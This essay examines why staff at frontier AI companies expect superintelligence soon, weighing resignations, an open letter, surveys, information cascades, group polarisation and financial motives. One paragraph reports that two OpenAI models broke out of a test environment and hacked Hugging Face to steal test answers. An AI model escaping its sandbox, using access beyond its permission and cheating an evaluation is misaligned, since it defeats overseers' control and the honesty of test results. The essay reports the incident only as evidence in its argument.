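Large-scale lying is the least likely explanation. Thousands of people have worked at these companies and some left angry, so a private consensus that superintelligence was a story for investors would be hard to keep secret. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at the companies anonymously, which removed most of the benefit of lying. Every participant from a frontier developer had thought about AI automating AI research and said it was regularly discussed at work. Even firm sceptics accept that insiders are sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but likes that Coxon's thread "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking".

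Indifference fits some executives better than researchers. Altman tends to make AGI sound modest to business audiences and glorious on his blog, as an indifferent speaker would. But a sincere speaker might also adapt to his audience out of politeness, so this isn't strong evidence.

Self-deception is much harder to rule out, because a self-deceiver may quit a job or turn down money just as readily as anyone else. Only the last column of the table separates the two, and that requires watching how people handle unwelcome evidence over a long period. Personal sacrifice can therefore show that people believe what they say, but not that they have good reasons for believing it.

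### Resignations and forfeited shares

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving when he did. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at the company for only four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest, meaning that they can keep them if they leave. If he had waited until November, he could have posted the same warning while owning stock in a company that was about to go public. He also said he was leaving the industry. He still has a financial interest in AI looking powerful because he owns shares in OpenAI, and his new fame may be useful because he hopes to work on telling the public what the next few years of AI will look like, but neither makes it plausible that he was lying.

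It's much less clear that his resignation is evidence of what goes on inside the companies. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon held his views before he worked on frontier models. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a reported 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. This is thin support for Goertzel's larger claim that the resignation was part of an organised media campaign, and he concedes that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt". But his narrower point is a good one, because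 if Coxon already held these views when he joined, his resignation is weak evidence about what he saw there.

Others had left before him. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, quit Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Mills presumes that those who resigned after years of work had already collected their shares. Sutskever went on to co-found a company to build superintelligence, and Leike joined Anthropic. Leaving one superintelligence project for another is good evidence that someone thinks the work can succeed, but weak evidence that they think it is too dangerous to do.

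The number of people who hear a warning does not indicate its value. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's drew more than 100 million, although Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical. He attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public was already angry about data centres by September 2026.

Resignations are also a biased sample. An employee who leaves because he has decided that superintelligence is hype has nothing alarming to announce, so he will probably leave quietly, and nobody knows how many have done so. Staying isn't evidence of disbelief either. As Stanciuc describes it, everyone involved seems to think the risk is real but that stopping alone would only give the lead to whoever worries least. A person who expects superintelligence soon, and thinks it will go better if careful people work on it, would stay.

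### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several frontier developers published a short open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there was a real risk that capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

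The letter's signatures are the closest thing to a count of worried insiders. A copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon and Hubinger both signed. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures by early August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces a rough estimate of the share of each workforce that had signed by the first evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The workforce totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and recruiters, and many employees may not have heard of the letter by then. The 90% of Anthropic employees who hadn't signed therefore didn't necessarily disagree, but the letter can't prove what most employees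 think.

Signing also carried little risk. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their company's leaders. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have feared consequences, though people have other reasons to keep their names off public lists.

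The statement's wording made signing even easier. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signers who barely agree with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose predecessor Yudkowsky co-founded, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, and he approved of it as a way to win signatures. It also makes the signatures less informative, though they do show that more than a thousand employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, thought automated AI research was close enough to start preparing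 for.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pausing is expensive, but any company whose product had just broken into another business would stop to find out why, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI expects superintelligence.

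### What researchers said in interviews

Public statements over-represent people who like making them. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked researchers privately what they thought. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

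One question was whether there is already a fairly clear, continuous path to AI systems that do AI research. Someone could answer yes and still doubt that superintelligence would follow. Most of the researchers at frontier developers saw a clear path. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Former employees of frontier developers had mixed views. The groups overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one researcher at a frontier developer expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing" picture of self-improvement.

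The groups agreed on more than this suggests. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Favaro and Clark later identified the same gap in Claude. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will change a field, so it would be hard to train a model to have them. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion also pointed to shortages of computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, and data, which came up in five.

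Participants gave several explanations for why the groups differed. A former frontier researcher attributed it to experience, because people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Others blamed academic culture. A professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Inside the companies, leaders encourage people to talk about it. Some participants at the companies said that "deep believers" leave academia to join the companies, and more sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

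The study is useful for these reasons but can't measure the size of the gap. Its groups are so small that chance could strongly affect the result. Suppose six of the seven frontier researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even if employer had nothing to do with belief, a gap at least that large in that direction would turn up about once in 18 such studies. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and others through personal contacts, so their academics had probably thought about the subject more than most. Ordinary academics may be further from the companies' view. One author alone developed the categories, and Claude sorted the transcripts by each participant's position for the charts that compare the groups.

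### What larger surveys found

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger and more varied group between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than a post on X does.

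Respondents divided 100% among three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and shortens years of research to months or days. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people can.

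In their main results, Karger and colleagues combine company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". The table shows the range of the middle half of each group's answers on the rapid scenario, and the growth each group expects if that scenario happens.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Median US growth per year in 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
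| Economists | 7–20% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 5–20% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 4.0% |
| General public | 5–25% | 4.5% |

The AI experts and the economists gave rapid progress about the same odds, but they differed much more about its effect on the economy. Within groups, too, Karger and colleagues found that most disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. No group's median growth forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

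In the combined figures, at most a quarter of the AI experts, or about 13 of the 52, gave rapid progress more than a 20% chance. Even if all 13 worked at companies, the other 14 of the 27 company employees gave it 20% or less. So about half of the company employees or more thought rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely. Some of them would not count as insiders, because the sample included well-funded start-ups and companies that only apply frontier models. The scenario also requires capable robots, which superintelligence does not. But Karger and colleagues drew the names at random within each company, and the result looks very different from the September posts. Insiders who speak up may differ from their quieter colleagues as much as companies differ from universities.

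The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects new forecasts every month from AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, so it shows how their views change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Outsiders were moving slowly towards the companies' view. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance.

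They may have been moving too slowly. The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours over the next eight months. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

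The panel's dates for AGI look much later than any the companies give. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist, in most panellists' judgment, before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Amodei thinks "powerful AI", a more demanding standard than the panel's AGI, could be a year or two away.

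But the question's wording makes the comparison shaky. In the main text, the institute defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote instead defines it as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. A machine better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best could meet the first definition and fail the second, which is close to a definition of superintelligence. Respondents also had to forecast when most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. Experts could argue about that for years after AGI arrives, so the 2050 date is partly a forecast of expert opinion. The summary of the wave also doesn't separate people at frontier developers from everyone else.

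In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported that 76% of 475 survey respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People still cite this survey as proof that researchers reject the companies' claims, but the respondents were judging the approaches of that time, before the models of 2026 existed.

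### Access, selection or interest

Insiders might be more confident because they use models months before the public does and see which experiments work. If this explains the gap in confidence, insiders should be better than outsiders at predicting checkable results, such as the next model's score on a published test. The gap should also shrink each time a company releases a model, because outsiders then see what insiders had seen. Within one company, people with access to the newest models should be more confident than colleagues in similar jobs who lack it. Early access better explains disagreement about next year than disagreement about 2050, because seeing models a few months early helps little in forecasting decades ahead.

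Selection would produce the same gap even if nobody learned anything at work. Coxon may be an example. To detect selection, researchers would have to question people when they receive a job offer and again a year later, including those who turned the offer down. If new employees are as confident on their first day as they are after a year, the job didn't convince them. Studying former employees would also help, if researchers traced all of them and not just those who post. The four former employees in Field's study had mixed views, but that might mean only that doubters are more likely to leave.

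Financial interest is the remaining possible explanation. In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions. If money shapes what they believe, confidence should rise with the size of a person's stake, even among people who have the same access and were equally confident when they joined. It should also fall after they sell. Selling alone would be weak evidence of what they believe, because diversifying is sensible whatever one thinks of AI. A better test would compare the forecasts that the same employees give confidentially before and after they are free to sell.

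## How a belief spreads and settles among developers

A belief can become common in a company even if nobody there wants it to be true or is unusually gullible. Several ordinary mechanisms can cause this, and most of them work on true beliefs as well as false ones.

### Who joins and who leaves

Selection can make a belief common within a company without anyone being persuaded. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers believe that superintelligence is near, and 10% of these believers but only 1% of the doubters join a company that is trying to build it. The company gets ten believers and nine doubters, so about 53% of its staff hold the belief on their first day.

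Now suppose that 20% of the doubters and 10% of the believers leave each year. After three years, 73% of the believers remain but only 51% of the doubters, so believers make up about 61% of those left, even though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who saw that 61% of the company believed, compared with 10% of the whole profession, might well conclude that working there persuades many people.

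Real companies also hire, and if this one replaces everyone who leaves with people from the same pool, the believers' share reaches about 59% after three years and eventually settles near 69%. If it doubles its staff every year instead, the share never gets much above 55%, because most employees arrived too recently for departures to have changed the mix much. Frontier developers have grown very fast, so who they hire has probably affected their share of believers more than who leaves.

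These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the ten-to-one ratio. At three to one, only 25% of new staff would be believers. Nobody has measured the real ratio, though some participants in Field and colleagues' study had noticed this kind of selection.

Departures can also make it look as if staying at a company longer persuades people. In the example, 53% of new staff believe, compared with 61% of those who have stayed three years. So even if senior employees are more concerned than junior ones, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote, the reason might be that unconcerned colleagues left before they became senior.

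### Copying the people ahead

People also learn from what others choose. In an information cascade, each person does best by copying those who chose before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a long line of sensible people can all make the same mistake this way.

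Imagine that Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to join a project to build superintelligence. Before considering any evidence, the project is as likely to be feasible as not. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what the earlier people chose, but not their evidence.

Ann has only her own evidence, so she joins if it is favourable. Bob can work out Ann's evidence from her choice. If she joined and his evidence is also favourable, he joins too. If his is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

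Carol sees that both of them joined, but her own evidence is unfavourable. Ann's evidence must have been favourable, and it cancels Carol's, so everything depends on what Bob's choice tells her. He joins whenever his evidence is favourable and half the time when it isn't. If the project is feasible, he therefore had a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 chance of joining. If it isn't feasible, he had a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 chance. So Carol should put the probability that the project is feasible at

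0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 57%

Carol joins despite her own evidence. She would also have joined if her evidence had been favourable, so Dan, the fourth person, learns nothing about her evidence from her choice. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people may join because of two early choices, one of which may have been made by coin toss.

The cascade can easily go the wrong way. If the project is feasible, Ann and Bob both decline with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and both join with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. Otherwise their choices differ and cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

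0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

A person who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching a thousand predecessors barely helps. If eleven people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 8% of the time.

The first person to decide has a great deal of influence. If Ann's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob should follow her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him then copies her too. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from simply following their seniors. At AI companies, senior people may speak first. One researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues, approvingly, that the company's leaders raise the subject of AI automating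 AI research "on their own".

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose a thousand people have joined, and then someone publishes evidence against the project that is only as reliable as one person's private evidence. Before looking at her own evidence, the next person would have thought the project 75% likely to be feasible, and the publication lowers that to 57%. If her own evidence is also unfavourable, her estimate falls to 36% and she declines to join. The thousand people before her don't outweigh this, because all but the first few were copying. In a numerical example with evidence that is right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade if no public evidence appears, and a 98% chance if there are, on average, ten public releases along the way.

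This limits how much cascades can explain about AI companies, because developers release new models and test results all the time. Staff also discuss their reasons with each other, and in the cascade model mistakes don't last once people can see each other's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades generally don't form when people can adjust their behaviour slightly in response to what they know, for example by raising an estimate from 10% to 15%. The cascade model is a better fit for yes-or-no decisions, such as an investor's decision to fund a company because others have, and for questions that the next AI model won't help to answer, such as whether progress will continue far beyond human ability.

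The summer of 2025 provides a rough test of whether the belief is a cascade. *Between Hype and History*, in American Affairs, reports that many people who follow Silicon Valley took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that August as a sign that making models larger had stopped improving them much. Stronger models came out within months, and the pessimism looked premature. Opinion that swings this far on so little information behaves much like a cascade. Field's team was interviewing researchers at the time, and most of those at frontier developers still saw a clear path to automating their own work. Nobody had measured their confidence before the launch, so it may have fallen. Still, a belief that survives bad public news probably has some support that a cascade lacks, such as private evidence or social pressure.

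### Discussion among people who already agree

People who already lean one way tend to lean further that way after discussing the matter together, an effect called group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups of Colorado residents to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder generally became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed with each other less afterwards.

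One cause is that like-minded people bring a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose six colleagues each know three reasons to expect superintelligence soon that none of the others know, and all six know the same single reason to doubt it. After talking over lunch, each may know eighteen reasons for and still only one against. Each could reasonably become more confident if the eighteen were a fair sample of what there is to know, but they mainly reflect who took part in the conversation. Another cause is that people like to go slightly further than the rest of their group in whatever direction the group approves of.

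A belief can spread and settle easily in San Francisco's AI industry. American Affairs describes a surprisingly small world in which researchers at rival companies studied together, used to work together or met at the same parties. All seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI. Ideas travel through private chats, shared documents and informal blogs, and people there don't reject an argument just because its conclusion is weird. Their openness helps them notice something unprecedented, but it also removes one of the usual checks on a group talking itself into a belief.

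Surveying staff when they join and again later could detect polarisation as well as selection. If polarisation is occurring, the average answer should move further in the direction it already leaned, and the spread of answers should shrink. A shift in the average alone could just mean that staff had learned something.

Public predictions of when AGI will arrive vary widely. *The Scaling Era* (2025), the book under review in American Affairs, collects podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with leading figures in AI. Their dates for AGI run from 2025 to 2040, and some declined to give one. The reviewer reasonably argues that mere hype would have produced more uniform answers. But the book leaves out the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks LLMs are a dead end. The reviewer calls the result "a community talking to itself". Nearly all its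 members expect AGI within years rather than generations, though they disagree about the year.

### Critics unheard and critics distrusted

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) describes two ways a community can lose touch with its critics and argues that people often confuse them. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get all their news from friends. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but distrust them for being outsiders. Members also trust each other unusually highly and must share certain core beliefs to belong, including those that justify distrusting outsiders.

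Exposure to critics affects bubbles and echo chambers differently. It can burst a bubble, because the members were only missing information. In an echo chamber it may do nothing or even backfire, because a leader who predicted that outsiders would attack the group looks well informed when they do. Nguyen's example is a cult whose members believe that ghosts from Mars control everyone else's mind, and who take each outsider calling them lunatics as confirmation. Something milder could happen at an AI company, where an engineer who has been told that professors deny progress out of wounded pride would hear a professor's objection as more evidence of that pride.

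Patel's book looks more like a bubble than an echo chamber, because he later interviewed Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, who are more cautious about what scaling can achieve. The companies don't look much like bubbles, since their researchers know the critics' arguments well enough to recite the ones that failed.

It's harder to say whether they are echo chambers. One researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that academics seemed "less clued in" than many politicians and members of the public. But another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI discuss these questions at work, which doesn't fit Nguyen's requirement that members share the core beliefs. Some distrust is also reasonable. A critic who has repeatedly and wrongly predicted a plateau deserves less attention, whoever employs them. Distrust becomes a problem when people discount critics because of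 where they work. An experimenter could measure this by showing staff the same objection under either a colleague's or a professor's name and asking them to rate it.

Sceptics can also form an echo chamber. If they dismiss every statement from an AI company as advertising, whether it is reassuring or alarming, nothing an insider says can count as evidence. Nguyen notes that conspiracy theories often protect a group by treating many independent outsiders as a single source. Critics do the same when they treat the views of many engineers as a single corporate message.

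### Groupthink

Many people would call all of this groupthink, a word the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in 1972 in a narrower sense. He meant that a close-knit group's wish for unanimity overrides its judgement of the alternatives. His best-known example was the decision by President Kennedy's advisers to support the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed the plan in writing but said little against it in the meetings, for which he later reproached himself.

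Janis worked mainly from case studies of decisions whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find the expected faults in the bad ones. Experiments have given his theory only patchy support. In 1977 Matie Flowers tested close-knit and less close-knit teams, with leaders who either pressed for their own solution or encouraged discussion. Teams with pushy leaders came up with fewer solutions, but closeness made no clear difference. Later experiments have also supported the part of the theory about leaders better than the part about closeness, which Janis considered central.

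The theory also fits AI companies awkwardly. One symptom it describes is a shared illusion of invulnerability, which is hard to find at a company whose head of alignment science tells the public that AI could kill everyone. The finding about leaders is more relevant, because Altman and Amodei both publish essays in which they predict roughly what will happen and when. A company could check how much this matters by asking some employees to list ways the forecast might fail before they read such an essay, and others after. If the second group listed far fewer, the essay would be narrowing what people consider.

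### Doubters who keep quiet

A company may also look more united than it is. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the speed at which eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the dissidents. Many citizens had hidden their opposition, so nobody knew how widespread it was.

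A small difference in one person's willingness to speak up can decide whether others do. Suppose ten employees privately doubt that superintelligence is near. The first will say so regardless, the second will say so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second employee were slightly more timid and also waited for two colleagues, the first would speak and nobody would follow. All ten would still have their doubts, but a visitor would hear them from only one person.

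A silent doubter hasn't changed his mind, whereas Carol, in a cascade, honestly concludes that joining is the better bet. Silence is also usually harder to break than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity enforced by penalties tends to grow stronger as more people conform, while a cascade with a million followers is no stronger than one with three.

In universities, the pressure is on believers to keep quiet. A researcher at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that academics feel they can't discuss an intelligence explosion because they might "lose funding or something". That is an outsider's impression, but a PhD student in the same study also described the risk of ridicule. If both kinds of pressure exist, they make the gap in belief between companies and universities look larger than it is. Suppose 40% of researchers in each place believe that superintelligence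 is near. If half the doubters at the company keep quiet, believers make up 57% of those who speak up. If half the believers at the university keep quiet, they make up only 25%.

Anonymous surveys help if people trust the anonymity. A list experiment is a neater way to study sensitive opinions. Half the staff see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "superintelligence is unlikely within ten years". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of staff agree with the extra statement, and no individual has had to admit it. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a frontier developer. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, many company employees thought rapid progress by 2030 unlikely, which is consistent with there being many quiet doubters.

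### Evidence that outsiders lack

Insiders may also agree because they have all used models that outsiders haven't seen yet, and this advantage could grow. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Many thought releasing such a model would help competitors, and others pointed out that computing power is scarce. One former frontier researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case renting that computing to customers would be a waste. Another participant expected companies to sell smaller models trained to imitate the large ones. If these predictions are right, outsiders will increasingly judge progress by products that are well behind the best models. Insiders' confidence will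 then be better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

Long-serving insiders also remember objections that turned out to be wrong. Those failures are evidence, though mostly about the specific claims that failed. If a critic wrongly said that LLMs would never write working programs, people should trust that critic less about the next model, but the mistake doesn't show that AI will learn to choose research questions well. Academics remember instead that AI researchers made huge promises for decades and repeatedly failed to deliver.

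Chinese developers also work with strong LLMs, but participants in the study who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that companies there "just want to use AI to make some money". This is second-hand testimony from a few people in 2025, and Chinese developers had less computing power and less advanced models than the American companies. Still, the contrast suggests that the evidence from working with LLMs doesn't fully explain the American companies' belief, and that who founds a company, and for what purpose, matters a good deal.

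### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued that the people closest to a technology can be less confident in it than committed users who didn't build it, contrary to a common assumption. He had studied how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate. The people who built the guidance systems and measured their accuracy were fairly uncertain, because they knew about the approximations and awkward test results. Officials who were committed to the missiles but hadn't built them were much more confident. Uncertainty rose again among people further away, such as supporters of rival weapons. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore has a trough in the middle, where the committed users are.

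The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, however, concluded that people who worked closely with climate models but hadn't built them sometimes knew of limitations that the modellers were "unwilling, and perhaps unable, to countenance". She did fieldwork at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, where some meteorologists who used the models or wanted to test them complained of a "fortress mentality" among the builders. One said that the builders had "built themselves into a shell into which external ideas do not enter". The quotations appear in Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, which treats them as a scandal. Lahsen's narrower point was that builders aren't always the best judges of what they build, and this doesn't show that the models were wrong.

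At an AI company, the builders are the researchers who train the models, and the committed users include sales staff, many executives and investors. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the researchers should be less sure than the executives that superintelligence is coming. There are hints of this. Altman has written that the path to superintelligence is mostly lit, while Favaro and Clark weren't sure that today's methods can produce good research judgement. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, so this is hardly a contrast between researchers and executives. Amodei is an executive too, and when Patel asked him why AI improves so predictably with scale, he answered "we still don't know", according to American Affairs. Nobody has asked a company's researchers, sales staff and investors the same questions and compared their answers.

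Lahsen's pattern fits the evidence somewhat better. Field's team recruited many participants through papers and workshops on subjects such as AI for coding and scientific research. Many of the academics therefore worked closely with LLMs but hadn't built the leading ones, much like Lahsen's meteorologists, and they tended to be more doubtful than the builders. Another reason to expect a resemblance is that the trough depends on builders and committed users being different people. Missile engineers don't use the missiles they build, but climate modellers rely on their own models for research, and AI developers now use theirs for most of their programming. AI developers therefore see the flaws that a builder sees, but as users they also see the models work every day.

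Neither pattern transfers perfectly to superintelligence because, unlike the missiles and the climate models, it doesn't exist. Engineers who train today's models know where those models fail, but nobody knows that about a system that hasn't been built. For today's models, Lahsen's study suggests also asking skilled outsiders who use them every day, such as independent evaluators and engineers at other companies who build products on them.

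## Money, purpose and fear as motives for belief

Selection, cascades and polarisation can fill a company with believers even if none of them wants to believe. But most people at frontier developers have a motive to believe in superintelligence, such as money, a sense of purpose or a fear of being left behind, and any of these could affect how they treat the evidence.

### How a wish becomes a belief

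Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion as well as by evidence. Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that the wish affects reasoning mainly by biasing what people remember and which arguments they construct. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers more of her successes than her failures, and may invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

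This process has a limit, because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and so they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". An engineer can't convince herself that a program works if it crashes every time she runs it. She has much more room to believe what she wants about whether AI will outclass every human researcher by 2030, because she can make a respectable-sounding case for it by citing steep trends, or against it by citing decades of broken promises.

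People reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgements to others. In experiments Kunda reviewed, this expectation reduced several biases, but only if people had it before they saw the evidence. A company that wants honest forecasts from its staff should therefore tell them at the start that it will score their forecasts.

People can hold a convenient belief for reasons other than its convenience. Critics in the 1970s pointed out that people who have usually succeeded will expect to succeed again, whether or not they want to. In the same way, an engineer who has seen four models in a row beat expectations may expect the fifth to do so. That belief is convenient for her if she owns shares, but she might have held it without them.

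People may also want the rewards of holding a belief more than they want it to be true. The philosopher Dan Williams argues in Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) that many unfounded beliefs are responses to social incentives. People benefit from spreading some of these beliefs, such as flattering ones about their own group, and signal loyalty with others. At an AI company, employees could benefit from spreading the belief that their work is the most important in history. They could also signal loyalty by believing that superintelligence is three years away, if colleagues treat that belief as a sign that someone is serious. According to the abstract of *Socially adaptive belief*, people expect such rewards unconsciously. Groups also reward members who find justifications for what everyone prefers to believe. So a researcher who writes a clever essay on why superintelligence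 is near gains status, and her readers gain the respectable case that Kunda thinks they need.

Pretending to believe would earn the same reward as believing, since colleagues can't see the difference, but it is harder to keep up for years among people one works with every day. An anonymous survey would expose the pretenders but not the people whom social rewards had sincerely convinced. Those people should gradually become less convinced if they move somewhere that rewards a different view.

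### Equity and pay

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. The company sold its new shares at $83, so the average option was worth about $80 before the first trade.

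Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, reports that roughly 5,300 employees hold a combined stake of $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, reports a similar figure. The average is misleading because a few early employees own so much. In the estimates that Cameron cites, about 600 people had more than $100 million and at most 2,800 had more than $10 million, so the typical employee had something like $10 million. These figures are modeled estimates, and former employees own some of the equity.

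*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders held about 240 million shares. Each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Many other employees have made pledges too, and *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), a New York Times essay, reports that Anthropic staff have committed billions of dollars to nonprofits, many of which try to prevent AI catastrophes. Such pledges are good evidence against simple greed, but they don't remove the financial motive, because someone who plans to spend the money on preventing a catastrophe wants the shares to rise just as much as someone who plans to spend it on themselves.

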